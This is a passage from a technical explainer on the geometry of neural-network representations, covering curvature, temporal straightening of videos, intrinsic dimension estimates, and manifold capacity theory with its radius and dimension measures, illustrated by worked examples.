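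The bending helped a linear readout. Poole and colleagues used linear regression on the output layer to fit a random function on the circle, and the fit was closer for deeper networks. When a curve turns through many dimensions, a linear classifier can split its points into two groups in many different ways, as in the example of the eleven frames.

They also placed a hyperplane in the last layer and traced it back to the input. Some of the boundary's curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers it was traced back through. A flat boundary in a late layer can therefore correspond to a highly curved one in the input space. But the networks were untrained and there were no classes to separate, so the result shows what depth makes possible, not how training uses it.

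### Synthesising the shortest path between two images

In a trained network, a geodesic can show whether a layer straightens a particular kind of change, such as an object's movement across the image. Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, start with two images that differ by a known transformation and search for a sequence of images between them that minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{10}\lVert f(x_n)-f(x_{n-1})\rVert^2,$$

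where f(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x. Minimising squared distances makes the path short and spaces its points evenly. Different sequences can give the same activations, so the method then chooses the one with the shortest path in pixel space.

If the layer straightens the transformation, the sequence reproduces it, and the object moves steadily from one position to the other. Otherwise, the sequence takes another route. In raw pixels, for example, the shortest path is a fade, and the middle frame shows two faint copies of the object. A layer that is insensitive to too many changes also fails, because its shortest path can include changes unrelated to the transformation.

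Hénaff and Simoncelli tested the third pooling layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, with a shift of 8 pixels, a rotation of 4° and an enlargement of 10%. The layer failed on all three, and the middle frames of the geodesic sequences looked like double exposures. They attributed this to max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 region and so samples the image too coarsely. When they replaced it with a smoother kind of pooling, which squares the activations, blurs the resulting map and takes the square root, the sequences came close to the true transformations.

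Deeper pooling layers also gave better sequences. The third did better than the second, and the second better than the first, even after the pooling regions in the two earlier layers were enlarged so that units in all three covered similar areas of the image.

The evidence is visual and comes from a few images. But the original VGG-16 was among the best image classifiers of its time, so good classification did not require straight paths for these simple transformations in this layer. Hénaff and Simoncelli suggested that retraining the network with the smoother pooling might improve recognition. Retraining would be a more direct test.

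### Straightening natural videos

A straight path is easy to extrapolate because adding the last step to the current point gives the next point. According to the temporal straightening hypothesis, the visual system therefore represents natural videos along straighter paths than the ones they follow in pixel space.

An experiment with 18 people and 12 short natural videos supports this. On each trial, a viewer saw three frames. The middle frame was identical to either the first or the last, and the viewer reported which of the two was different from it. The viewers' errors gave an estimate of the perceptual distance between every pair of frames, and these distances constrain the curvature. For example, if a path has two steps of length 1 with a 90° turn between them, its ends are 1.41 apart, compared with 2 if the path were straight.

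The median curvature was 23° lower in human perception than in pixels. For simulated viewers whose perception kept the pixel curvature, the same analysis gave a 4° rise, so the estimation method doesn't explain the fall. The experimenters also made artificial videos that faded from the first frame to the last, which are perfectly straight in pixel space. The estimated curvature of these videos rose by 53° in the human viewers and by 29° in the simulated ones.

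Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, found the same pattern in the brain. They recorded seven populations of neurons in area V1 of anaesthetised macaques and showed the frames in random order to exclude responses to motion. Relative to simulated neurons that preserved the pixel curvature, the median curvature of the neural responses was 9.9° lower for natural videos and 24.4° higher for artificial fades. For natural videos, only 23 of the 127 recordings were significantly straighter when tested individually.

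The V1 experiment presented videos away from the centre of gaze, which might explain why its effect was smaller than the one in human perception. *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories* tests this explanation. People still straightened natural videos by a median of 40.4° in peripheral vision, compared with 45.7° at the centre of gaze, so stimulus position probably isn't the reason.

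By contrast, AlexNet and several other image classifiers increased the curvature of the natural videos from the human experiment, while a simple two-stage model of the retina and V1 reduced it. These classifiers are accurate, so they must make object classes easier to separate even though they increase the curvature of natural videos. The comparison is indirect, because curvature was measured on video frames and accuracy on photographs of other objects.

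Straightness can also be a training goal, as in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (Niu, Savin and Simoncelli, 2024). *Straightening of natural videos through local temporal integration* (Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen, 2026) proposes that straightening helps tell apart events that are opposites in time. Straightening single frames can't do this, because a video of a door opening and the same video in reverse contain the same points. They therefore have the same convex hull and curvature, and no hyperplane can separate them. A layer can distinguish them only if it combines several frames.

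Curved features also occur in language models. When Llama 3.2 1B processes a list of integers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, its activations at layer 15 follow a curve as the distribution's mean changes. Linear probes can still identify the mean accurately. But when experimenters try to change the model's estimate of the mean by moving the activations in a straight line, the spread of the numbers it predicts also changes. Moving the activations along the curve keeps the spread nearly constant.

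### Curvature around single images

In *Data Representations Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, Kaufman and Azencot (2023) measured curvature in image classifiers using still images. For each image, they made 1,024 near-copies by removing different combinations of its ten weakest components, then passed them through the network. At each layer, they fitted a curved surface to the resulting points and used its second derivatives to calculate how sharply it bends in each direction. Their score is the average absolute curvature over all directions and images.

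In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.00016 at the input and 3.0 at the output. It rose steeply in the first block, stayed fairly level through most of the network and jumped at the last layer. Six VGG and ResNet networks had profiles of this shape. Untrained networks had a similar rise at the start, but their last layers were almost flat, so the final jump results from training.

Kaufman and Azencot suggest that images of the same class gather in sharply curved peaks, which makes the classes easier to separate. The jump in curvature in ResNet-18 is weak evidence for this, because it occurs across a purely linear layer, which cannot create separability. A linear layer can still change the curvature score by shrinking the surface, and this one also reduces 512 dimensions to 10, so the score averages over far fewer directions.

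The size of the final jump, divided by the average curvature of all layers, was larger in more accurate networks. For ResNet-50, it was 14 with the usual regularisation and 8 with none. The same relationship appeared in networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-100 with between 10 and 100 classes. But more classes make the task harder, so the number of classes may drive both the accuracy and the jump. The near-copies also cover only the immediate surroundings of each image, so the score does not measure where the other classes are.

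### Intrinsic dimension and participation ratio

Another property of a layer's representation is its intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe its points, even if they lie on a curved surface. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, although it takes two dimensions to draw it.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN, which uses the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If μ_i is the second distance divided by the first, the most likely dimension for M points is

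$$\hat d=\frac{M}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\mu_i}.$$

In higher dimensions, the two neighbours tend to be at more similar distances. If the average of log μ_i is 0.05, so that the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first, the estimated dimension is 20.

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 ImageNet classifiers, with 500 images from each of seven classes. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the average intrinsic dimension of a class rose to between 100 and 120 at 20–40% of the depth, then fell towards the output. For images from all classes together, the intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer was about 12 in ResNet-152 and 25 in AlexNet. Across the networks, this dimension had a correlation of 0.94 with test error. In untrained networks, the intrinsic dimension stayed almost constant across the layers.

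The early rise did not make the classes harder to separate. ResNet-50 was one of the 14 networks, and Alain and Bengio's probes on that architecture became more accurate almost steadily from input to output.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise between layers. Nearly every kind of layer has a limit on how much it can stretch distances, and no function with such a limit can increase the dimension of its input. The early rise in estimated dimension must therefore reflect something other than the true dimension. They also found this rise in three language models whose layers all have 4,096 dimensions, so changes in width can't be the cause.

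In the early layers of these models, distances to near and more distant neighbours grow by similar amounts, so the ratios in the TwoNN formula move towards 1 and the estimate rises. The estimates also closely followed the entropy of the representation's eigenvalues, which is high when variance is spread evenly over many directions. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that published dimension profiles mainly track this spread. Multiplying one coordinate by a large factor leaves linear separability unchanged, but *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) warns that it can reduce the measured dimension to one.

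The participation ratio, which Harvey and colleagues applied to the difference between two representations, measures this spread directly when applied to a single one. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along its principal directions, then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10. Two directions with variances of 100 and 1 give 1.02, because nearly all the variance lies along one of them.

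Neither number depends on class labels. The four-point square with activations of 1 and −1 has a participation ratio of 2, and its classes are not linearly separable. Adding a third unit with activations of 0.1 for class A and −0.1 for class B makes the classes separable but raises the ratio only to 2.02. Swapping the labels of one A point and one B point then leaves the ratio at 2.02, though the third unit no longer distinguishes the classes.

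Dimension is also an unreliable guide to curvature. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, about 200 directions accounted for 90% of the variance, but TwoNN estimated the dimension at about 18. Ansuini and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the points lie on a curved surface. However, Kaufman and Azencot found that such gaps did not match their curvature estimates across the layers of ResNet-18. The gap was large in the first two layers, while curvature was low in the first and much higher in the second.

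### Paths from layer to layer

Lange and colleagues treat each layer of a network as a point and the network as a path from the images to the labels. They define the distance between two layers as the arccosine of their linear CKA, so the distance is 0° for a perfect match and 90° for a CKA of zero. The labels are also a point in this space, because a table with one row per image and a 1 in the column for that image's class is also a representation.

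Lange and colleagues trained ResNet and VGG networks of various sizes on CIFAR-10 and computed the distances using 1,000 test images. The networks' paths moved gradually towards the labels but strayed far from the shortest path, though less so in wider networks. At each layer, they also measured the angle between the direction back to the previous layer and the direction on to the next, which is 180° on a straight path. The angles clustered just above 90°, and training made the paths less straight in shallow, wide networks, although Lange and colleagues had expected training to straighten them.

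One possible reason is that a single layer can't move its representation in every direction. Another is that CKA may be the wrong distance, although a distance based on the rotation that best aligns two representations gave similar results. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) instead measures each step by the size of the weights needed to make it. Under this measure, a network trained to keep its weights small approximates a geodesic by construction, but in fully connected networks the path can contain jumps.

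The distance to the labels does not measure linear separability. Under ordinary linear CKA, the four-point square is 90° from its labels. Adding a third unit with activations of ½ and −½ makes the classes separable but reduces the distance only to 80°. The distance is zero only if the layer collapses each class to a single point and places these points at equal distances from each other, which is much more than linear separation requires.

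## What is manifold capacity and how is it computed?

Manifold capacity is the largest number of object manifolds (one per class) per dimension that a hyperplane can usually separate when each manifold is randomly assigned to one side. For example, a layer with a capacity of 0.1 can keep about 100 classes separable in 1,000 dimensions. Unlike curvature or intrinsic dimension, capacity depends directly on whether separating hyperplanes exist. It can also rank layers in which all the classes are separable, because it measures how few dimensions the separation needs.

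### From points to classes

By Cover's theorem, the share of dichotomies of P points in N dimensions that are separable drops steeply around a load (P/N) of 2. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, distinguishes this critical load from the highest load at which every dichotomy is separable. That load is 1 and corresponds to the VC dimension, a standard measure of a classifier's flexibility.

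We replace each point with an object manifold, whose points all share one label, so P is now the number of classes instead of the number of points. P manifolds have 2^P dichotomies, however many points each one contains, and the load is still P/N. When P and N are both large, the probability that a random dichotomy is separable drops sharply at a critical load, which is the manifold capacity α.

Chung and colleagues knew of no general way to extend Cover's count to manifolds, so they started from a theory of separable points that the physicist Elizabeth Gardner developed in the late 1980s.

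### Gardner's theory

Cover counted dichotomies, whereas Gardner fixed a typical random labelling and calculated the volume of weight vectors that satisfy it. Each additional point rules out some weight vectors, and at capacity the remaining volume shrinks to zero. This approach also works when every point must be at least some distance κ, called the margin, from the hyperplane. For random points whose coordinates have a variance of one, the capacity α₀ is given by

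$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0(\kappa)}=\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}(t+\kappa)^2\,\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt.$$

With no margin, the integral is ½ and the capacity is 2, as in Cover's result. With a margin of 1, the capacity falls to 0.52, so a linear classifier can separate only about a quarter as many points in the same space.

Unlike Cover's count, Gardner's result depends on how the points are distributed, and it is exact only in the limit where P and N grow without bound at a fixed ratio. But it shows what the separating hyperplane is like as well as whether one exists. For instance, Chung notes that at zero margin half the points are support vectors, which are the points closest to the hyperplane and determine its position.

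### Upper and lower limits

The capacity is 2 when every class has collapsed to a single point. Adding points to a class can only lower it, because the hyperplane must keep all of them on the same side.

Suppose instead that each class consists of M independent random points, so P classes contain MP points. The points in a class must share a label, but this doesn't change the probability that a hyperplane through the origin can separate the two labels. Flipping a point's label has the same effect as reflecting the point through the origin, and if the distribution is symmetric about the origin, the reflected point has the same distribution as the original. All labellings are therefore equally likely to be separable, including those that give every point in a class the same label. The limit is MP = 2N, so the capacity P/N is 2/M.

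Now suppose that each class fills an unbounded flat surface of D dimensions, such as an infinite line or plane. A hyperplane can keep the whole surface on one side only if it runs parallel to it, so the weight vector must be perpendicular to all D of the surface's directions. If the classes extend in unrelated directions, P of them use up PD of the N dimensions. Each class is a single point in the remaining N − PD dimensions, so the limit is

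$$P=2(N-PD),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{P}{N}=\frac{2}{1+2D}=\frac{1}{D+\frac12}.$$

The table shows what these limits mean for a layer with 4,096 units:

| Each class is | Capacity | Example | Classes separable in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 2 | 2 | 8,192 |
| M unstructured points | 2/M | 0.04 for M = 50 | About 164 |
| An unbounded D-dimensional surface | 1/(D + ½) | 0.095 for D = 10 | About 390 |

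Chung and colleagues show that classes of finite size and dimension D have a capacity between 1/(D + ½) and 2 if their centres and directions are in general position. For classes of M points, 2/M is better understood as a baseline than as the minimum, which is how *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* also treats it, because capacity can fall below 2/M. Two random points per class give a capacity of 1, but two points far apart on opposite sides of the class's centre give a capacity close to 0.67, because they constrain the hyperplane almost as much as an infinite line does.

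### Measuring capacity by random projection

A trained network has a fixed number of units in each layer, and the supply of classes is limited. Experimenters therefore raise the load by removing dimensions instead of adding classes. The procedure in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* is as follows:

1. Record a layer's activation vectors for M inputs from each of P classes. The classes must be separable in the full N dimensions.
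2. Choose a smaller number of dimensions n and project all the vectors onto n random directions.
3. Assign each class to one of two sides by a coin flip.
4. Test whether a hyperplane puts every point on its assigned side.
5. Repeat the test with new random choices to estimate how often it succeeds.
6. Use a binary search to find the n at which half the tests succeed.

This value of n is the critical dimension, and the capacity is P divided by it. With 50 classes, a critical dimension of 25 gives the maximum capacity of 2, and a critical dimension of 500 gives 0.1. If each class had 50 unstructured points, the critical dimension would be about 1,250.

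Step 4 is a convex problem, like training a linear probe, so a failed test means no separating hyperplane exists. In step 2, experimenters can pick n random units instead of n random directions. The results are very similar unless the layer's activity is very sparse, with few units responding to any one input.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, define the critical dimension without a 50% threshold. If p(n) is the probability of success in n dimensions, they use

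$$N_{\mathrm{crit}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(1-p(n)\bigr).$$

If p(n) jumps from 0 to 1, this sum counts the dimensions below the jump. If p(n) rises gradually and symmetrically, the sum roughly equals the n at which p(n) reaches 50%. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) print p(n) in place of 1 − p(n) in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*. This is probably a slip, because it would give a lower capacity to classes that are easier to separate.

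### The mean-field formula

The projection method needs many separability tests, each on all the classes at once. Chung and colleagues derived a formula that handles one class at a time. It is a mean-field formula, meaning it replaces the combined effect of all the other classes with random noise.

Suppose a class varies in D directions around its centre. With one more coordinate for the direction of the centre itself, each point of the class is a vector S with D + 1 coordinates. The calculation has four steps:

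1. Draw a vector T of D + 1 independent numbers from the standard normal distribution.
2. Find the vector V closest to T that satisfies V·S ≥ 0 for every point S in the class.
3. Calculate the squared distance between V and T.
4. Average this squared distance over many draws of T.

The average is the inverse of the capacity:

$$\frac1\alpha=\Bigl\langle \min_{V}\bigl\{\lVert V-T\rVert^2 \;:\; V\cdot S\ge 0\ \text{for all } S \text{ in the class}\bigr\}\Bigr\rangle_T.$$

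V is the part of the separating weight vector w that lies in the class's own D + 1 dimensions, with its sign reversed if the class has a negative label. The condition V·S ≥ 0 therefore means every point in the class is on the correct side. The weight vector is a sum of contributions from all the classes, and T is what the other classes contribute in these dimensions. If their directions are unrelated to those of this class, T looks like random noise. V − T is what this class must add to move all its points to the correct side.

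If the contributions of different classes are uncorrelated, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of w, which is set to N in the theory. At capacity, P times the average squared distance therefore equals N, so the average is N/P, or 1/α. Some of the contributions are in fact correlated, but the full derivation, which uses the replica method from statistical physics, gives the same formula.

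For a class with only one point, T is a single number. A positive T already satisfies the condition and a negative T has to move to zero, so the squared distance is zero for half the draws and T² for the other half. Its average is ½, which gives the familiar capacity of 2.

A class with two points shows more of how the formula works. Let the first coordinate be the direction of the centre and the second the direction in which the class varies, and put the points at (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three possible draws are:

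| Draw T | Closest allowed V | Squared distance | Point that determines the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 0 | None |
| (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 0.2) | (0, 0) | 1.04 | (1, −0.2) |

The average over all draws is exactly 1, so the capacity is 1, the same as for two unstructured points. If we move the points to (1, r) and (1, −r), the formula becomes

$$\frac1\alpha=\frac32-\frac2\pi\arctan\frac1r.$$

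The capacity approaches 2 as the class shrinks to a point (r → 0). It is 1.26 at r = 0.5 and 0.83 at r = 2, and it approaches 0.67 as the class grows into an infinite line (r → ∞).

When classes have different shapes, we calculate the capacity of the mixture by averaging their inverse capacities and inverting that average, so the classes that are hardest to separate affect it most. If half the classes have a capacity of 2 and half have 0.1, the capacity of the mixture is 0.19, far below the ordinary average of 1.05.

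### Anchor points

In the second draw above, only the point (1, −1) is on the wrong side, and the change V − T is (0.5, −0.5), half of that point's vector. In general, V − T is a non-negative multiple of some point in the class's convex hull, which Chung and colleagues call the anchor point. In the third draw, both points are on the wrong side and the anchor point lies between them, at (1, −0.2), so it isn't the activation vector of any input. When V − T is zero, as in the first draw, the anchor point is defined as the point of the class closest to the hyperplane, so that every draw has one.

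Anchor points extend the idea of support vectors, which comes from support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that find the hyperplane with the largest margin. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of its support vectors. When several support vectors belong to one class, their total contribution is a multiple of their weighted average, which lies in the class's convex hull. This average is the class's anchor point, so the weight vector can be written as

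$$\mathbf w=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\lambda_\mu\, y_\mu\,\tilde{\mathbf x}_\mu,\qquad \lambda_\mu\ge 0,$$

where y_μ is the label of class μ and x̃_μ is its anchor point. If we replaced every class with its anchor point, the best hyperplane would stay the same.

A class's anchor point depends on the other classes and on the labels. When another class moves or gets a different label, the hyperplane turns and may touch the first class at a different point. Each class therefore has a distribution of anchor points, which the mean-field formula samples by drawing T at random. An input inside the convex hull of the others in its class has no effect on this distribution. An input on the boundary has more influence if it often helps determine the anchor point. Manifold radius and dimension are statistics of this distribution that connect capacity to the shape of the classes.

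### When classes are not independent

The formula assumes that the classes' centres and directions are random and unrelated. Shared directions can greatly change the capacity. If many unbounded ten-dimensional classes all extend in the same ten directions, the normal vector of a separating hyperplane has to be orthogonal to only ten directions in total, not ten per class. The capacity is then close to 2 instead of 0.095.

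Shared structure in the centres, by contrast, usually makes random dichotomies harder to separate. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* corrects for this by finding a few directions that many of the centres share and removing them from all the activation vectors. It then applies the formula to what remains.

A later version of the theory, called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), avoids the assumption by treating all the classes together:

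$$N_{\mathrm{crit}}=\Bigl\langle \min_{v}\bigl\{\lVert v-t\rVert^2 \;:\; y_c\,(v\cdot z)\ge 0\ \text{for every } z \text{ in every class } c\bigr\}\Bigr\rangle_{t,\,y}.$$

Here t and v have N coordinates, and v must put every class on the side given by its label y_c. The average is over random vectors t and random dichotomies y. If the classes lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, the problem splits into a separate one for each class, and dividing by P gives the earlier formula. If classes share directions, the joint calculation uses their actual positions.

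Chou and colleagues explain in *Two Speeds of Learning* that the earlier version's assumptions often fail for real data. They estimate the critical dimension from 200 random vectors t, using a standard convex solver. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* reports that the gap between this kind of estimate and the simulated capacity shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

### Checking the theory against simulation

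Chung and colleagues first compared their formula with simulations on artificial classes, including ellipsoids, many-sided solids and closed curves. They also built ellipsoids whose widths came from the GoogLeNet classifier's last-layer responses to one class of ImageNet photographs. The formula still agreed well with the simulations, even though these ellipsoids varied in 1,023 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions and the theory assumes that each class has far fewer dimensions than the layer.

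*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* extended the comparison to classes of real images in AlexNet and VGG-16. The researchers took 50 classes, sampled 4,096 units per layer, and computed capacity both by random projection and by the mean-field formula with the correction for shared centres. The two estimates agreed well throughout both networks. They also agreed in AlexNet for smooth classes, each made by shifting or skewing one image by many different amounts.

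The comparison on photographs used only the 10% of images in each class that AlexNet classified most confidently, about 100 per class. A likely reason is that the projection method requires classes that are separable in the full layer. Fifty unstructured classes of 100 images each have a critical dimension of about 2,500, which is within the 4,096 sampled units. With all the images, roughly 1,000 per class, the critical dimension would be about 25,000. The mean-field formula can still give an estimate then, but the projection method can't confirm it.

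The theory also predicts that the number of separable classes grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so capacity should not depend on how many classes the experimenter uses. In the simulations, capacity varied only modestly with the number of classes and leveled off at about 50 classes. Capacity measured on a data set with only ten classes, such as CIFAR-10, may therefore differ from the value for many classes.

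This agreement is good evidence that the formula's approximations introduce little error in these networks. However, both methods use the same images and the same kind of random dichotomy, so their agreement can't show whether capacity is the right measure for a particular task.

### Random dichotomies and the task's own labels

Most random dichotomies group unrelated classes, such as cats, lorries and teapots against dogs, spoons and aeroplanes. A network that learns to recognise cats doesn't need to make these separations, so capacity may be a poor measure of separability for the labels that matter. For example, a layer that groups animals in one region and vehicles in another makes animals easy to separate from vehicles but makes random dichotomies harder on average.

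One reply is to change the dichotomies. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues define the critical dimension for any chosen set of dichotomies, including those that leave some classes out, and they use all pairs of classes. Choosing the dichotomies makes the measure more relevant to a task, but the results are not comparable with a capacity based on random divisions of all the classes.

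Chung and colleagues also extended their theory to unequal divisions, such as one class against all the rest. The hyperplane then needs an offset to take advantage of the imbalance. When each class is a single point and only 1% of the classes are positive, their formula gives a capacity of about 19 instead of 2. The gain disappears for large classes, because it requires the fraction of positive classes times the squared manifold radius to be well below 1. Equal random divisions can therefore understate the advantage of a layer with compact classes when the task is to pick out one class at a time.

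Another reply is that capacity describes the whole range of readouts a layer could support. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) call their version of capacity an average-case analogue of an SVM. An SVM finds the best hyperplane in the full space, while the critical dimension averages over many random projections.

*Two Speeds of Learning* illustrates the difference with two bell-shaped clouds of points in a plane. The clouds are centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and each has a horizontal standard deviation of 1. The best linear classifier uses the horizontal direction and is 98% accurate, however far the clouds spread vertically. If we instead project the points onto a line at 45°, the best accuracy is 98% for a vertical standard deviation of 0.1, 92% for 1 and only 58% for 10. The critical dimension rises with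 the vertical spread, although the best classifier's accuracy stays the same.

This is useful if the readout is imperfect or if one layer has to support many different readouts. Chou and colleagues point out that a readout trained on limited data can't be expected to find the best direction exactly. The argument is weaker for the last hidden layer of a classifier with fixed classes and plenty of training data. Its readout doesn't use a random direction, so the vertical spread may affect it very little. For that layer, a probe on the actual labels measures separability more directly.

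### The number of samples per class

Capacity also depends on how many inputs the experimenter takes from each class. An extra input either falls inside the class's convex hull and changes nothing, or enlarges the hull and can make separation harder. Measured capacity therefore tends to fall as the sample grows, and for unstructured classes it halves when the number of inputs per class doubles.

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* addresses this by dividing capacity by 2/M, the value for unstructured points with M inputs per class. A result of 1 then means that the classes are no easier to separate than random groups of points. This is a useful baseline, but the result still depends on M. If every class collapses to a single point, the capacity is 2 for any M, so the normalised capacity equals M. The same geometry would therefore give 50 with 50 inputs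 per class and 1,000 with 1,000.

The choice between the two scales can also change which classes appear to benefit more from the network. The most confidently classified tenth of each class had a higher capacity than the full class, as expected for fewer and more similar images. But when capacity was measured relative to the unstructured baseline, the full classes improved more across the layers.

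Experimenters can generate as many samples of a smooth class as they like by shifting or skewing an image. The researchers increased the number of samples until the capacity nearly stopped changing, which approximates the capacity of the complete continuous class. This isn't possible for a class such as "dog", because a new photograph can always extend the hull.

For natural classes, the practical solution is to fix the number of samples. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues draw 30 random points from each class, partly to ensure the classes are separable, and average over 50 repeats. This allows fair comparisons between networks or stages of training within one study. But the resulting capacity describes classes of 30 points, so it can't be compared directly with one from a study that used 100 points per class.

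## How does capacity tie separability to geometry?

The anchor points that determine a layer's capacity also define a size and a dimension for each class. For unrelated classes, these two numbers are usually enough to recover the capacity. When separability changes between two layers, researchers can therefore ask whether the classes became smaller or vary in fewer directions. The centre correlation describes how the classes are arranged relative to each other.

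### Radius, dimension and centre correlation

In the mean-field calculation, each random draw T gives a class one anchor point. Let s be the displacement of this anchor point from the class's centre, divided by the length of the centre vector. Let t be the part of T in the directions in which the class varies. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* defines the manifold radius R and the manifold dimension D by

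$$R^2=\bigl\langle\lVert s\rVert^2\bigr\rangle,\qquad D=\Bigl\langle\Bigl(t\cdot\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}\Bigr)^2\Bigr\rangle,$$

where both averages run over many draws. A radius of 0.8 means that a typical anchor point is 0.8 times as far from the centre as the centre is from the origin.

The dimension D measures how closely the anchor point can line up with the random vector t. In a ball, the anchor point lies directly opposite t, so D is the average squared length of t, which equals the ball's number of dimensions. If a class varies mainly in a few directions, its anchor point can line up with only a few components of t, so D is smaller.

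For the two-point class at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the three example draws gave anchor points at distances of 1, 1 and 0.2 from the centre. Over all draws, R is 0.90 and D is 1. R is less than 1, even though both points are 1 from the centre, because the hyperplane sometimes touches both points at once and the anchor point then lies between them.

The centre correlation is the average absolute cosine of the angle between the centres of two different classes:

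$$\rho=\Bigl\langle\frac{|c_\mu\cdot c_\nu|}{\lVert c_\mu\rVert\,\lVert c_\nu\rVert}\Bigr\rangle_{\mu\neq\nu}.$$

It is 0 if all the centres are perpendicular and 1 if they all lie on one line through the origin.

### How manifold dimension differs from the participation ratio

The participation ratio measures how many directions have substantial variance, weighting every point in a class equally. Manifold dimension gives more weight to the points that help determine the separating hyperplane, and it can be larger or smaller than the participation ratio.

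Suppose a class has 200 points, two on each of 100 perpendicular axes, all at distance r from the centre. The participation ratio is 100 for any r. If the class is small, the hyperplane touches it at a single point, on the axis where t has its largest component. Chung and colleagues show that the manifold dimension is then only about 2 log 100, or 9. With r = 0.1, their theory gives a capacity of about 1.3. A 100-dimensional ball of the same radius would have a capacity of about 0.5, so using the participation ratio as the dimension would make this class look much harder to separate than it is.

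Their other example is an ellipsoid with 200 dimensions, in which ten half-widths are r and the other 190 are r/10. Its participation ratio is 14 at every size. Their formulas give the following values as the ellipsoid grows around a centre at a distance of 1 from the origin:

| Largest half-width r | Participation ratio | Manifold dimension | Manifold radius | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 14 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
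| 1 | 14 | 19 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 14 | 65 | 0.78 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 14 | 192 | 1.10 | 0.009 |

When the ellipsoid is small, only its ten wide directions constrain the hyperplane. As it grows, the 190 narrow directions become wide enough to constrain it too. The ellipsoid triples in size between r = 1 and r = 3, but the manifold radius hardly changes because the hyperplane turns almost parallel to the long axes and touches the ellipsoid closer to its centre. Manifold radius is therefore not simply a measure of size, and enlarging a class may mainly increase its measured dimension.

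### The ball approximation

For classes with a high manifold dimension, capacity is close to that of balls with the same R and D. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, had already calculated the capacity of balls, and a simple approximation follows in three steps:

1. A hyperplane clears a ball only if the ball's centre is far enough away. For a ball with many dimensions, the required margin is about R√D.
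2. Points on the ball's surface are typically √(1 + R²) times as far from the origin as the centre is. Rescaling for this gives a margin of R√D/√(1 + R²).
3. When the margin κ is large, Gardner's capacity for points is about 1/κ².

Combining these steps gives

$$\alpha\approx\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}.$$

Suppose that between two layers the manifold radius falls from 1.1 to 0.8 and the manifold dimension falls from 40 to 20. The approximation gives the capacity before and after, and for each change alone:

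| Radius R | Dimension D | Capacity | Classes separable in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 40 | 0.046 | 187 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.064 | 262 |
| 1.1 | 20 | 0.091 | 374 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.128 | 525 |

Halving the dimension doubles the capacity and reducing the radius multiplies it by 1.4, so together they multiply it by 2.8. On a logarithmic scale, the dimension accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. In absolute terms, the split depends on the order of the changes, because reducing the radius adds 0.018 to the capacity before the dimension is halved and 0.037 after.

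The exact formula for balls gives 0.045 and 0.119 for the first and last rows, so the approximation is 2% and 8% too high, respectively. At R = 1, the exact capacity is 2/(D + 1), while the approximation gives 2/D.

The approximation requires R√D to be well above 1, and Chung and colleagues found that the equivalence with balls requires a D of about 5 or more. The approximation fails badly for small classes. With R = 0.1 and D = 20, it gives a capacity of 5, which is impossible because the maximum is 2. Stopping at step 2 and using Gardner's full formula gives about 1.0. The approximation also fails for the two-point class, where it gives 2.2 instead of the correct 1.

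The approximation works well for unstructured classes. If each class consists of M random points, *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* derives a radius of √(π − 1), or about 1.46, and a dimension of about 0.73M. With the exact expressions, the approximation gives 2/M, the known capacity. Manifold dimension, like capacity, therefore depends on the number of inputs per class, and is about 73 for 100 random points and about 147 for 200.

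### Changing the geometry directly

The same researchers edited AlexNet's activation vectors and measured the capacity again to test whether geometry determines capacity or only correlates with it across layers.

The researchers first enlarged each class by multiplying every point's distance from the class centre by the same factor. Capacity fell as the factor grew, both for classes of photographs and for smooth classes made by shifting a single image. They describe this as a change in size alone, but the ellipsoid example shows that enlarging a class can also raise its manifold dimension.

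They then replaced every class with a ball of the same manifold radius and dimension. For the smooth classes, they kept the real centres and directions of variation, rounded the dimension to a whole number and tested separability directly. The balls' capacities closely matched those of the original classes, including the photographs, whose capacities covered a hundredfold range. Two numbers per class were therefore enough to reproduce its capacity, whatever its other features of shape. But the radius and dimension come from the same anchor points as the capacity, so the match is not fully independent evidence.

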